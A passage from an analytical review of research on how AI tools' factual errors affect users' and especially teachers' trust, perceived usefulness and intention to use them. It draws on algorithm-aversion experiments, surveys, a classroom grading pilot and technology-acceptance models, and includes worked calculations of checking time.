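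The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. More errors reduced reliance, but by less than one might expect. Someone who took the demonstration at face value and didn't mind risk would bid half a dollar times the success rate, which gives $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a fall of 20 cents rather than the actual 6. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could, which would explain why the bids were low overall but not why they fell so little. If people expected their own prompts to work 60% as often as those in the demonstration, the bids would have been $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15, which is still a fall of 12 cents. A more likely reason for the small fall is that participants already had views about AI tools, and ten diagrams were not enough to override them.

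Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the first. This gap matters because the first error could do the most damage. In the calculation with two kinds of tool, the first error accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall in expected accuracy. If participants reasoned that way, most of their loss of trust happened before the comparison began. If they reasoned like the experienced user, the first error may have lowered bids no more than each later one did, which was by about a cent and a half.

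Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to hurt more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a gap of about five cents but could have missed a smaller one. On a questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be, however, errors on easy diagrams lowered ratings significantly more. So the type of error may have affected what people thought of AI without much affecting what they would pay for it.

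This result is compatible with the finding that blatant mistakes do the most damage. In the diagram experiment, participants saw a sketch of the intended diagram alongside the tool's attempt, so they could spot failures on both hard and easy diagrams. For a teacher, though, errors on easy tasks are often easier to spot, because she can check simple arithmetic at a glance but may have to work through a hard proof.

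Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online in the winter of 2024–25 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Most participants were in Germany and Switzerland, and 187 used tools such as ChatGPT. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss.

These figures are hard to interpret, though they look milder than the laboratory results. They depend on people remembering how much they used to trust the tool. Some of those who reported no change may never have noticed a hallucination, since 18% of users said they had not come across one. People who had stopped using ChatGPT also had less reason to fill in a survey about it. On the other hand, 82% already knew that such tools hallucinate. Like the students who knew why their aid might err, people who expect mistakes have less reason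 to change their opinion of a tool when they find one.

A few participants lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Their experience is close to that of the history teacher, who sees a single clear error in a tool she had relied on. But the evidence is a few written comments, and the survey didn't measure these participants' trust before they saw the example.

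### Trust over repeated use

Trust keeps changing after the first error. When experimenters ask people to rate their trust after every trial, a failure usually lowers the rating more than a success raises it. Much of this difference could be sound reasoning rather than bias against machines. A good tool rarely makes errors, so each one is more informative than a correct statement. For the experienced user who expects 95% accuracy, a correct statement raises her estimate by 0.05 percentage points and an error lowers it by 0.94, or 19 times as much.

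Real people depart from both calculations in other ways. In the first, a teacher who sees 19 correct statements and one error ends up with the same belief whatever the order. Freel et al. (2025) cite research in which people gave more weight to recent events than to earlier ones. A chatbot that made its one mistake this morning may seem worse than one with an otherwise identical record that made the same mistake in September. Freel et al. also note that people tolerate minor misclassifications, while a failure with high stakes can do lasting damage. Both calculations ignore this difference in severity, counting a wrong date and a dangerous instruction for a chemistry practical as one error each.

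Ryser and colleagues found that some people who had lost a lot of trust lost it suddenly, such as those who reacted to the example in the survey. Others described a gradual decline, and one recalled having believed almost naively that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly. People whose trust declined gradually may be unable to identify a single error that changed their minds.

About 11% of participants also said they adjusted their trust in the tool to what was at stake. One trusted the information fully "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. The information is equally likely to be true in both cases, but the participant is less willing to depend on it when it has to be correct.

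### Is a large drop irrational?

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people avoid algorithms "erroneously", and they have good evidence. Participants lost money by avoiding the algorithm in the first study, where its predictions would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Most of those who saw both sets of results had seen the algorithm do better, so they had the relevant information. They also lost confidence in the algorithm after its small errors more reliably than they lost confidence in people after larger ones.

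But the fall in confidence was not itself a mistake. The researchers also asked participants to estimate the algorithm's accuracy and their own, and these estimates can be compared with the actual results. For the admissions task, the actual rates below are calculated from the bonuses, which paid $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

| | People who had seen no results | People who had seen the algorithm's results | Actual |
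| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions: algorithm's predictions within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Admissions: participant's own predictions within 5 percentiles | 37% | 33% | 14% |
| Airline task: states the algorithm ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Airline task: states the participant ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 17 | 9 | 2 |

People greatly overestimated the algorithm at first. After seeing it perform, they lowered their estimates, but these were still too high. In the admissions task, they did not lower their estimates of their own performance to match, so they ended up thinking they were slightly better than the algorithm when they were slightly worse. In the airline task, they lowered both estimates and still rated the algorithm higher than themselves, yet they became less likely to bet on it. That choice is harder to defend because their own estimates favored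 the algorithm.

So a large drop in trust can improve calibration if trust was too high to begin with. This may also apply to a teacher who had assumed that a chatbot looks up its dates in an encyclopedia. Finding one invented date should make her doubt its other dates too.

High stakes are another reason to react strongly to one error. Suppose the history teacher can check a date in one minute, but a wrong date that reaches the class takes her 20 minutes to put right, because she has to correct it in the next lesson and re-mark the quiz. Checking saves her time on average if the chance of an error is above 1 in 20, or 5%. Before the error, in the calculation with two kinds of tool, she expected about 3% of statements to be wrong, so she could reasonably leave them unchecked. Afterwards she expects about 14%, so it makes sense to check every date, even though she still thinks the chatbot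 is right about 86% of the time. For a staffroom quiz, where a wrong date causes perhaps five minutes of argument, she could go on using it unchecked.

She also doesn't know where the remaining errors are. If a chatbot accurately marked its doubtful statements, she could check those and trust the rest. Without accurate marking, one error casts doubt on every other statement. By her own estimate, the chance that a new plan with 40 checkable statements is entirely correct fell from about 60% to about 21% after she saw the error. Even if only one statement is wrong, she may have to check all 40 to find it. Participants in the forecasting studies didn't have this problem, because they could not check forecasts one at a time and their pay depended only on which source was more accurate overall.

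These replies justify checking more, but they aren't enough to justify giving up the tool. If the plan saves her an hour and checking 40 statements takes 40 minutes, she still gains 20 minutes, less any time spent correcting the plan. Dropping the tool would make sense if checking took all the time it saved, as Purcell says it does for maths questions, or if she kept missing errors she wouldn't have made herself.

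The replies also apply to sources other than machines. Her own plans contain errors that she can't locate, and so do textbooks and colleagues' worksheets. If she found one wrong date in a colleague's timeline, corrected it and used the rest, she would need a reason to treat the chatbot's timeline differently. One possible reason is that she knows her colleague is careful about railways and unreliable on the Corn Laws, but doesn't know where the chatbot is weak. If she does know, or if the chatbot has the better record, rejecting it over one wrong date while still using the colleague's timeline is algorithm aversion.

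## What teachers say and do after AI tools make mistakes

No known experiment has randomly given teachers either correct or faulty AI output and then measured their trust, perceived usefulness or intended use. The closest experiments address other questions. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) randomly varied whether a course-advising session contained errors, but the AI was meant to catch invalid course choices and did not make the errors itself. A grading experiment with Greek teachers, covered by PsyPost, mainly examined whether they correct wrong suggestions. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, a 2025 study of educational software, describes how teachers' trust forms and lasts as "poorly understood".

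Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by giving history teachers the same lesson plan with the railway's opening date as either 1825 or 1835, recording who noticed the error, and asking everyone how much they would rely on the next plan. They could also ask, as *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) did in its study of AI lesson planning in low-resource schools, whether teachers trust AI recommendations as much as a fellow teacher's.

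With about 64 teachers in each group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust of half a standard deviation, or about a third of a point on the five-point scale that Viberg and colleagues used. If only half of the teachers noticed the wrong date, the average fall would be half as large, and the study would need about four times as many teachers. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*, call for controlled trials with university instructors. They suggest varying the training, the support and the complexity of the task, but don't mention varying whether the AI makes a mistake.

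So far, the evidence from teachers is mostly surveys about AI in general, some interviews, and one classroom pilot in which teachers came across AI mistakes during their normal work.

### General attitudes to AI

Viberg and colleagues surveyed 508 school teachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States between November 2022 and June 2023. The teachers rated nine statements about trust from 1 to 5, including "I fully trust using AI-based educational technology in my classroom". The average was 3.29, ranging from 2.93 in the US sample to 3.71 in the Israeli sample. Teachers also rated the benefits of AI and their concerns about it, and these ratings together explained 49% of the variation in trust. Among teachers who saw the same benefits, trust was 0.36 points lower on average for each additional point of concern.

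That last figure doesn't establish that errors raise teachers' concerns and so lower their trust. Each teacher answered the survey only once, and people who distrust AI for some other reason may report more concerns as a result. Many of the concerns also have nothing to do with false statements. One item is that algorithms do not understand the social and emotional side of teaching, which could be true of a tool that made no factual errors.

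Teachers who understood AI better and felt more confident with it reported more trust, which fits the aim of the training programme in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program* (Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues, 2022). Age, gender, level of education and subject did not predict trust. The differences between countries are less reliable, because none of the samples was nationally representative and the whole US sample came from one school district in upstate New York.

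Lyu and colleagues measured trust and distrust in generative AI separately. They invited about 1,000 instructors at one US university to take a survey in March 2024 and analysed 178 complete responses. The instructors rated six statements meant to capture trust and six meant to capture distrust. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, put the trust statements in one group and the distrust statements in another. Instructors with more trust tended to have less distrust, but some scored high on both. One of these had asked ChatGPT to summarise census data for a class, checked a sample of the results, and found that it did well on many simple questions. Lyu and colleagues call this approach "trust, but verify".

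The split is less surprising given how the statements were worded. The trust statements include that AI makes instructors more efficient and improves students' problem-solving, which are closer to perceived usefulness than to a willingness to depend on the tool. The distrust statements cover the accuracy of AI content, but also harm to students' skills, creativity and mental health. So the result mainly shows that an instructor can expect both benefits and harms. *Teachers’ AI Belief Profiles and Their Associations with AI Use*, a 2026 analysis of the international teacher survey TALIS, also uses separate questions for usefulness and risk. *Trust and Perceived Usefulness in GenAI-Assisted Assessment Adoption Among Design Teachers* (Wang and Sim, 2026) surveyed 352 teachers in China and found that trust and usefulness were separate judgments, which is a reason to measure them on separate scales.

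An error might make a teacher distrust an AI tool more without lowering the benefits she expects from it, if the two attitudes can change separately. For example, a history teacher could start checking every date a chatbot gives her and still expect it to save her time. This is only a possibility, because nobody has measured both attitudes before and after an error.

Much of the distrust in the instructors' written comments came from concerns about cheating, copyright infringement, energy and water use, bias, and the extra work of checking whether students had written their own assignments, rather than from errors. One instructor who banned AI from class said, "I have no experience with it". For each teaching task in the survey, between 64% and 76% of instructors had never used generative AI for that task. Researchers who find low trust among teachers therefore can't assume that those teachers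 have seen the tool fail, and better accuracy would do little to reassure teachers who object to AI for other reasons, such as its water use.

### A pilot in which teachers met mistakes

The closest evidence comes from a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a platform for schools, in Washington State in spring 2025. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 teachers who used it with more than 600 students aged roughly 11 to 18. The platform held conversations with students, graded their work and summarised their progress. The researchers collected surveys, interviews, weekly reflections and usage logs. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the grading part of the same pilot, in which 19 teachers took part and 13 returned a survey. The two reports share most of their data on grading,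 so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Four of the main report's nine authors work for Colleague AI. Two of them also co-wrote the grading paper, which lists their employer as Hensun Innovation. The teachers were paid volunteers who helped improve the product, and they may have judged it more favorably than teachers whose school had bought it.

Many of the teachers came to distrust the scores. A marine biology teacher had set an assessment out of 10 points, but the tool marked some students out of 20. An engineering teacher said the tool took off points for things that were not in the rubric. Some students also asked their teacher whether a grade was accurate when warm comments came with a low score.

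Teachers viewed the written comments more favorably. The marine biology teacher found them fairly accurate and objected only to the numbers attached. In the survey, 57% said the comments were clear and useful to students, teachers or both, while 24% called them vague or unhelpful and 18% incorrect or misleading. With 13 respondents, 18% is only two or three teachers, so the survey supports only a modest preference for the comments.

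Liu and colleagues write that a shifting scale or deductions outside the rubric "can quickly erode trust", even among teachers who are open to AI. This is their interpretation, since they did not measure trust in the scores before and after the mistakes. Some of the distrust came before the pilot, when 14% of the teachers already doubted that AI could grade accurately and reliably, and 57% had never used it for assessment. Complaints about inconsistent grading also seem rare. When Tian and colleagues sorted the teachers' comments by topic, they recorded only two, compared with 10 mentions of the need for human oversight and 29 of trouble setting up the tool. The examples show convincingly that the tool made mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how many teachers lost trust as a result.

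The teachers' actions are clearer. They often ignored or changed the scores, and they decided the final grades themselves. Many kept the comments as a first draft, and one had the AI rewrite its feedback as a single paragraph in a teacher's voice. In Lee and See's terms, the teachers' trust was fairly specific, because they rejected the scoring but kept using the comments.

The bad scores didn't ruin the platform's reputation either. The 14 teachers who answered the final survey rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8 out of 10 on average, though the third of teachers who didn't answer may have been less happy. It probably helped that the developers were changing the tool in response to complaints during those weeks. Developers of general chatbots rarely respond that way when someone finds a wrong date.

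### Tolerance by task and subject

The pilot teachers were much more willing to tolerate inaccuracy in some outputs than in others. The table shows their own judgments, so it leaves out any errors they missed.

| Output | Accuracy, according to teachers | Usefulness, according to teachers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports on a whole class's questions and difficulties | 53% completely accurate, 47% partly accurate | 94% useful for planning |
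| Summaries of a student's conversation with the AI | About two-thirds needed no changes | About two-thirds needed no changes |
| Written comments on student work | 18% incorrect or misleading | 57% useful |
| Scores | Inconsistent (no percentage available) | Often ignored or changed |

The groups behind these figures differ. The class reports received only 15 evaluations, the conversation summaries more than 140, and the comments come from the survey of 13 teachers. Even so, teachers considered almost half of the class reports only partly accurate, yet found nearly all of them useful. A report that a class is confused about osmosis can get a detail wrong and still help the teacher decide what to explain again. She can also compare it with what she has seen in lessons. For example, the reports on individual students tended to describe curious students who were testing the AI's limits as less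 engaged and in need of help, but a teacher who knows the student can easily correct this mistake.

When an AI tool gives a 7 to work that deserves a 9, the teacher has to work out the right mark herself, so the tool saves her no time. Liu and colleagues suggest that teachers judged AI conversations and AI grades by different standards. Teachers wanted conversations to have a suitable tone and length, while they wanted grades to follow the rubric, use a fixed scale and stay the same when the tool marked the work again.

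Trust in the grading also differed by subject. English and Spanish teachers were the most positive, and mathematics and computer science teachers trusted it least. Viberg and colleagues found no difference by subject, but they asked about AI in education generally rather than one tool's grading. Both results could be right if mathematics teachers are as open to AI as other teachers but had a worse experience with this tool. The tool handled diagrams, geometric figures and tables poorly, so their lower trust may have been justified.

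Another possible reason is that a wrong mark is easier to prove for a mathematics solution than for an essay. The studies of university essays found large gaps between AI and human marks, so the English teachers may have received equally unreliable scores but found the errors harder to notice. Nobody checked this in the pilot.

The comparison between subjects is weak. The 13 teachers in the grading survey were spread over several subjects, with only a handful in each. One report attributes a comment about confused students to a science teacher, while the other attributes the same comment to an English teacher. AI models have also become much better at mathematics since spring 2025, so a pilot today might find a different order of subjects.

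### Errors and disagreements

Teachers sometimes call an AI tool's output an error when they disagree with it. *Confirmation bias and trust*, a 2021 paper by Nazaretsky and colleagues, reports the attitudes of science teachers who had used several kinds of AI-based educational technology. The teachers were reluctant to accept a recommendation that contradicted what they already knew about their students. They also expected the AI to be "absolutely correct" even when grading open-ended questions, which may have no single right answer. The paper describes these findings as initial, and they predate ChatGPT. It does not report how teachers' trust changed after a particular error.

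Suppose an AI tool recommends extra work on fractions for a student whose teacher believes he has mastered them. The teacher may be right, since she has watched him work for months, but he may have learned to copy his neighbour. Until someone tests him, she cannot know whether the recommendation is wrong. If she counts it as an error anyway, her trust will fall whether or not the tool made a mistake.

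A hypothetical calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the teacher judges whether her students have mastered a topic and is right for 80% of them. The tool also judges each of 100 students, its mistakes are independent of hers, and she counts every disagreement as the tool's error.

| Verdicts that are really wrong | Verdicts that look wrong to the teacher | Of those, really wrong |
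| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 26 | 8 |
| 5 | 23 | 4 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |

In the first row, the teacher spots 16 of the 20 wrong verdicts and misses the 4 on which she makes the same mistake as the tool. She also rejects 16 of the 80 correct verdicts, so she sees 32 errors. If the developers then eliminate every mistake, she still sees 20, because she rejects the same 16 correct verdicts and now also disagrees with the tool on the 4 she gets wrong herself. The error rate she perceives therefore falls by only about a third.

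The teacher's reluctance is reasonable in the first row, where she and the tool are equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. In the third row, the tool is right in 19 of the 23 disagreements, so she would do better to test the student before rejecting the recommendation. But she usually doesn't know which row describes her situation.

Another problem with grading open-ended work is that there may be no single correct mark. A teacher who expects one will see an error whenever the AI's mark differs from hers. By the same standard, she would find errors in her colleagues' marking, since experienced markers also disagree with one another.

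Teachers in the Colleague AI pilot complained about both errors and matters of judgment. They reported that the tool marked a 10-point assessment out of 20 and took off points for something outside the rubric. Both are errors, because anyone can check the result against the teacher's instructions. They also complained that the tool applied standards above the students' current level, which is partly a matter of judgment. A mathematics teacher said that the comments saved time only if they matched how he or she would respond to the work, which even entirely true comments may not do.

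Teachers can also lose trust in an AI tool when its suggestions don't suit their students, even if it states nothing false. In *Exploring Factors Influencing Pre-Service Teachers’ Intention to Use GenAI for Instructional Design*, a 2025 interview study, one trainee complained that a classroom activity the AI had recommended looked impressive but that students could not take part in it. The trainee had good reason to be wary of the next activity it recommended. But how well a tool's activities work is poor evidence of how accurate its facts are, and vice versa.

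### Why teachers may differ from other users

Teachers differ from the participants in most experiments on AI errors in their expertise, their audience, their responsibility for students and the stakes of some of their tasks. No experiment seems to have tested whether any of these differences changes how teachers react to an error, so the evidence on each is indirect.

Expertise could increase or reduce the trust teachers lose when AI tools make mistakes. A history teacher notices more errors about history, so she has more reasons to lose trust. But she may also understand why a minor railway is harder to date than a world war, and expertise reduced the effect of blatant mistakes in the first experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues. In a survey by Viberg and colleagues, teachers with more years in the job had slightly fewer concerns about AI but no more trust in it.

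Teachers deal with students' wrong answers every day, which might make them more patient with an AI tool's mistakes. In *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills* (2024), 17 trainee physics and mathematics teachers in Sweden and Slovenia questioned ChatGPT about its answers in April 2023. Of their 27 dialogues, 21 started from a wrong answer, and correcting the chatbot sometimes resembled helping a real student. However, this was part of their coursework, so they had a reason to welcome the mistakes, unlike a teacher who needs a worksheet quickly.

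AI errors probably matter more to teachers in front of a class, where they are more embarrassing. If a student spots a wrong date during a history lesson, the whole class sees that the teacher did not check it, whereas nobody else knows if she finds it at her desk. *Adoption, Domestication, and Alienation*, a 2026 case study based partly on interviews with schoolteachers, found that worries about hallucinations created extra work, particularly in public teaching and evaluation. This suggests that teachers are more careful when others are watching. They may also lose more trust after a public error, but that is a guess.

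A teacher may limit what she hands over to AI because she feels responsible for her students, even when she thinks the tool is accurate. One science teacher in the Colleague AI pilot considered the tool's feedback better than her own. She asked her students whether it could grade all their work, and they all said no because they wanted her to read their work and see their jokes. A researcher who looked only at her behaviour might conclude that she distrusted the tool.

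Teachers can't assume that students share their view of AI. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) showed storyboards of AI in the classroom to 15 teachers and 16 school students in Germany and found that the two groups differed in how much they trusted it. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the study was about who should make decisions, not how people react to mistakes. But if students take an AI comment more seriously than their teacher does, they may act on an error that the teacher would dismiss.

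In Lyu and colleagues' survey at one university, instructors who taught only undergraduates scored 2.62 out of 5 on trust, compared with 3.15 for those who taught only graduate students and 3.39 for those who taught both. The difference might come from concern for less experienced students or from the kinds of courses the instructors teach, but the survey did not separate the two.

The difference between grading and drafting has the most support, because teachers in the pilot used the same platform for both and trusted it less with scores than with comments. The stakes are not the only possible explanation, since the scores may also have been less accurate than the comments, and it was certainly harder to keep only part of a score. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers could give teachers the same faulty comment on a student's essay, telling half of them that it was a private draft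 and the other half that it would go on the student's report.

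## How lost trust changes perceived usefulness and the intention to use a tool

Most research on how trust and perceived usefulness affect teachers' intention to use a tool relies on the Technology Acceptance Model. Lost trust probably reduces a tool's usefulness most directly by making wary teachers spend time checking its output. Surveys based on the model mostly leave out this checking time.

### The Technology Acceptance Model

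*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) explains acceptance by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes that a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe that using it would take no effort. Researchers measure each belief by asking people how much they agree with several statements, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaging the answers. For teachers, a typical statement about usefulness is "Using AI tools would improve my ability to teach mathematical concepts", and one about ease of use is "Learning to use AI tools would be easy for me".

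In simplified form, the model consists of two regression equations:

Usefulness = *a* × Ease + other influences

Intention = *b* × Usefulness + *c* × Ease + other influences

Researchers usually express scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If *b* is 0.4, teachers who rate a tool's usefulness one standard deviation higher than others who find it equally easy to use will, on average, have intention scores 0.4 standard deviations higher. Ease of use can affect intention directly, as measured by *c*, or by making the tool seem more useful, as measured by *a* times *b*.

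In Davis's first study, ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45, and in his second it correlated with expected future use at 0.59. Usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both studies, and his analysis suggests that ease of use matters mainly because it makes a tool seem more useful. A factual error, such as a wrong date, does not make a chatbot harder to operate, so if it changes a teacher's intention to use the chatbot, it probably does so through perceived usefulness or trust.

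### Where an error enters the model

In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Venkatesh and Davis (2000) added the quality of a system's output to the 1989 model. They surveyed 156 users of four systems at four organisations before each system arrived, and again one and three months afterwards. In the extended model, perceived usefulness depends partly on social pressure and partly on judgments about the work, including job relevance (whether the system suits the person's tasks), output quality (how well it does those tasks) and result demonstrability (how easily the person can see and describe the results). The model explained 40% to 60% of the variation in perceived usefulness and 34% to 52% of the variation in intention to use a system.

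Output quality is the natural place for an error to enter:

Usefulness = *a* × Ease + *q* × Output quality + other influences

If a wrong date lowers a teacher's rating of output quality by one standard deviation, the model predicts that perceived usefulness will fall by *q* and intention by *q* times *b*. Because teachers rate the output themselves, only errors they notice can lower the rating. The rating also covers more than accuracy. Sun, Jin and Li (2026), in *Determinants of perceived usefulness, satisfaction and behavioral intention of using AI*, asked English teachers in China whether the quality of AI-assisted lesson planning output is high. A teacher might disagree because the activities are dull, even if every fact is right.

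Later researchers added trust and perceived risk, often with questions adapted from research on online shopping and other internet services:

Intention = *b* × Usefulness + *t* × Trust − *r* × Risk + other influences

Mosia, Nannim and colleagues (2026), in *Preservice mathematics teachers' AI adoption intentions*, measured trust with statements such as "I trust that AI tools would provide accurate mathematical information" and risk with statements such as "I worry that AI could make errors that mislead students". These statements are close to opposites, yet the researchers treat them as evidence of separate causes in their model. The trust statement also measures a teacher's belief about accuracy, not whether she would depend on the tool when a mistake would have serious consequences.

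Another common framework is the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Guohua and Jingfang (2026) describe as having four core concepts. Performance expectancy is close to usefulness, and effort expectancy is close to ease. Social influence covers what colleagues and managers think a person should do, and facilitating conditions cover equipment and support. A factual error would mainly lower performance expectancy, so a teacher might still intend to use the chatbot if their head of department expects everyone to plan with it.

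### How checking uses up the time saved

Suppose the history teacher takes 60 minutes to write a lesson plan herself and 20 minutes to prompt the chatbot and edit its draft, so the chatbot saves her 40 minutes. Then she finds the wrong railway date and decides to check every statement in future plans. If checking takes 25 minutes, she saves only 15. If it takes 45, she loses 5 minutes on every plan. The chatbot is as accurate as before, but the added checking makes it much less useful to her.

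A tool loses less of its usefulness to a teacher when she distrusts only certain kinds of statements. If a plan contains 40 checkable statements and checking them all takes 25 minutes, each one takes about 38 seconds. If the tool saves her 40 minutes before checking, and she now doubts only the plan's ten dates, checking them takes about 6 minutes and she still saves 34 minutes.

Checking also prevents mistakes from reaching the class, which this sum ignores. Let *C* be the checking time, *n* the number of statements, *p* the share that are wrong, *d* the share of errors the teacher catches, and *k* the time it takes to put right an error that she misses. Her expected saving in minutes is then:

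Saving = 60 − 20 − *C* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *k*

The last term is the time she should expect to lose to uncaught errors. Suppose ordinary editing catches half of the errors, a full check catches 90%, and she loses 20 minutes in a later lesson to each uncaught error. The table shows how much time she should expect to save on a plan with 40 statements, depending on what percentage she believes are wrong. The 3% and 14% are her estimates before and after one error in the earlier calculation with two kinds of tool.

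| Share of statements she believes are wrong | Expected saving with editing only | Expected saving with a 25-minute check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 36 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 3% | 28 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 14% | −16 minutes | 4 minutes |

Before the error, her best choice is to edit the plan without a full check, and she expects to save 28 minutes. Afterwards she should check everything, and she expects to save only 4. A full check is worth the time if she believes more than about 8% of the statements are wrong. If the check took 45 minutes instead of 25, then after the error she would expect to lose about 16 minutes with or without it, so she would do better to write the plan by hand.

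These expected savings can be wrong. If only 1% of the chatbot's statements are wrong, she loses about 22 minutes per plan by checking them, and she would judge the tool nearly useless because she had underestimated its accuracy. A teacher who wrongly believed the 1% figure would expect to save 36 minutes per plan, but she would lose 16 minutes if 14% of the statements were wrong.

The formula treats the hand-written plan as free of errors, which understates the time the chatbot saves if the teacher makes mistakes too. At an error rate of 1%, editing alone lets through one error in every five plans, and the teacher loses an average of 4 minutes per plan as a result. If her own plans contain uncaught errors just as often, the two losses cancel out and the chatbot saves her the full 40 minutes. However, the 20 minutes cover only her own time. If nobody notices the wrong date, she loses no time,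 but her students still learn it. A teacher who counts that harm would use a higher figure for *k* and check more.

Sun and colleagues suggest that English teachers in China often spend extra time revising AI-written plans to fit the national curriculum and their students' level. They think this work may make teachers less willing to use AI, but their questionnaire did not measure the extra work. Questions about ease of use would probably miss it too, since they mostly cover learning and operating the tool. A teacher who spends 45 minutes checking a chatbot's work can still truthfully say that the chatbot is easy to use.

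### What surveys of teachers found

Sun and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how output quality relates to perceived usefulness. They surveyed 306 secondary school and 179 university teachers of English and found a standardized coefficient of 0.27. If two teachers rated AI the same for job relevance and result demonstrability, but one rated its output quality one standard deviation higher (about three-quarters of a point on the five-point scale), the model predicts that she would rate its usefulness 0.27 standard deviations higher, or about a fifth of a point.

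The coefficient from usefulness to intention was 0.43, and the coefficient from satisfaction with the tool was 0.18. Output quality had a total effect of 0.18 on intention through usefulness and satisfaction. A teacher who rated output quality a full point lower would therefore score only about 0.17 points lower on intention. The average intention was 4.16 out of 5, so even a fairly large loss of confidence in the output would leave a typical teacher quite willing to use AI. However, this conclusion treats a difference between teachers as if it were a change in one teacher.

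Trust predicted intention in the studies that measured both. *From Perception to Practice* (2025) surveyed 487 university teachers in China in late 2024 and found a coefficient of 0.48 from trust to intention. The coefficient for usefulness was higher (0.55) but much less certain. Its *p*-value of 0.091 misses the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper counts the hypothesis as supported. Based on the reported statistics, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.2. Teachers who feared that AI would replace them also trusted it slightly less, so low trust in this sample did not come only from doubts about accuracy.

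Mosia and colleagues surveyed 130 trainee mathematics teachers at one South African university. Trust was the strongest predictor of their intention to use AI (coefficient 0.38), followed by usefulness (0.26), awareness of AI (0.19) and perceived risk (−0.16). Ease of use had no significant direct effect. Usefulness mattered less to trainees who saw more risk. Each extra point in perceived usefulness went with an intention about 0.52 points higher among trainees who saw little risk, compared with 0.16 points among those who saw a lot of risk. Perhaps teachers who fear misleading their students hesitate to use AI even when they think it would help them.

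But there appears to be a mistake in the data or the reporting. The questions used a scale from 1 to 5, so an average can't fall outside that range, yet the paper lists risk scores from 0.70 to 6.21 and intention scores up to 5.88. All six main variables have at least one impossible score. Until the researchers explain this, their coefficients are weak evidence.

Studies also disagree about what counts as risk. In *Adopting Generative AI in Future Classrooms* (2025), 56 US trainee teachers tried Khanmigo for an hour and a half and then filled in a questionnaire. Usefulness, ease of use and confidence in their own ability predicted their intention to use generative AI, but perceived risk did not. That risk was mainly data theft or misuse, so the result has little bearing on factual errors. With only 56 trainees, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. In *Unpacking perceived risks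 and AI trust influences pre-service teachers' AI acceptance*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat safety and privacy risks separately, which makes it easier to tell what worries teachers.

| Study | Teachers | Usefulness to intention | Trust to intention | Risk to intention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | 485 English teachers, China | 0.43 | Not measured | Not measured |
| *From Perception to Practice* | 487 university teachers, China | 0.55 (not significant) | 0.48 | Negative |
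| Mosia and colleagues | 130 trainees, South Africa | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| *Adopting Generative AI in Future Classrooms* | 56 trainees, United States | Positive | Not measured | Not significant (mainly data risks) |

The coefficients are not directly comparable, because each one depends on what else is in the equation. For example, usefulness may look more important in a study that leaves out trust, because its coefficient then also reflects what the two have in common. The broad pattern is still fairly consistent, in that teachers who find AI useful and trust it tend to say they will use it. ElSayary, Al Murshidi and colleagues (2026), in *AI transformation in education*, also found that usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention among 332 teachers in the United Arab Emirates.

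### Why the surveys cannot show the effect of an error

Some of this agreement comes from overlap between the questions. A teacher who thinks that AI "increases my productivity in English lesson planning" will almost certainly rate its output well. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, output quality and usefulness correlated at 0.75. A general liking for AI could produce that figure even if neither belief affected the other. If liking correlated at 0.86 with each scale, the two scales would correlate at 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74.

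The questions within each scale are also very similar. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale, was at least 0.93 for every scale that Sun and colleagues used. For their three questions on output quality, this implies an average correlation of about 0.83 between answers, so the second and third questions add little information. Guo, Shi and Zhai (2024), in *Validating an Instrument for Teachers' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, warn that near-duplicate questions make a scale look more reliable while reducing the information it collects.

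Results can also depend heavily on which paths the researchers include in a model. The model that Sun and colleagues tested lets job relevance affect intention only through usefulness and satisfaction. Yet job relevance correlated more strongly with intention (0.75) than usefulness did (0.57). Recalculating the equation from their published correlations, with a direct path from job relevance to intention, lowers the coefficient for usefulness from 0.43 to about 0.11 and the one for satisfaction to roughly zero. The coefficient for job relevance is about 0.67.

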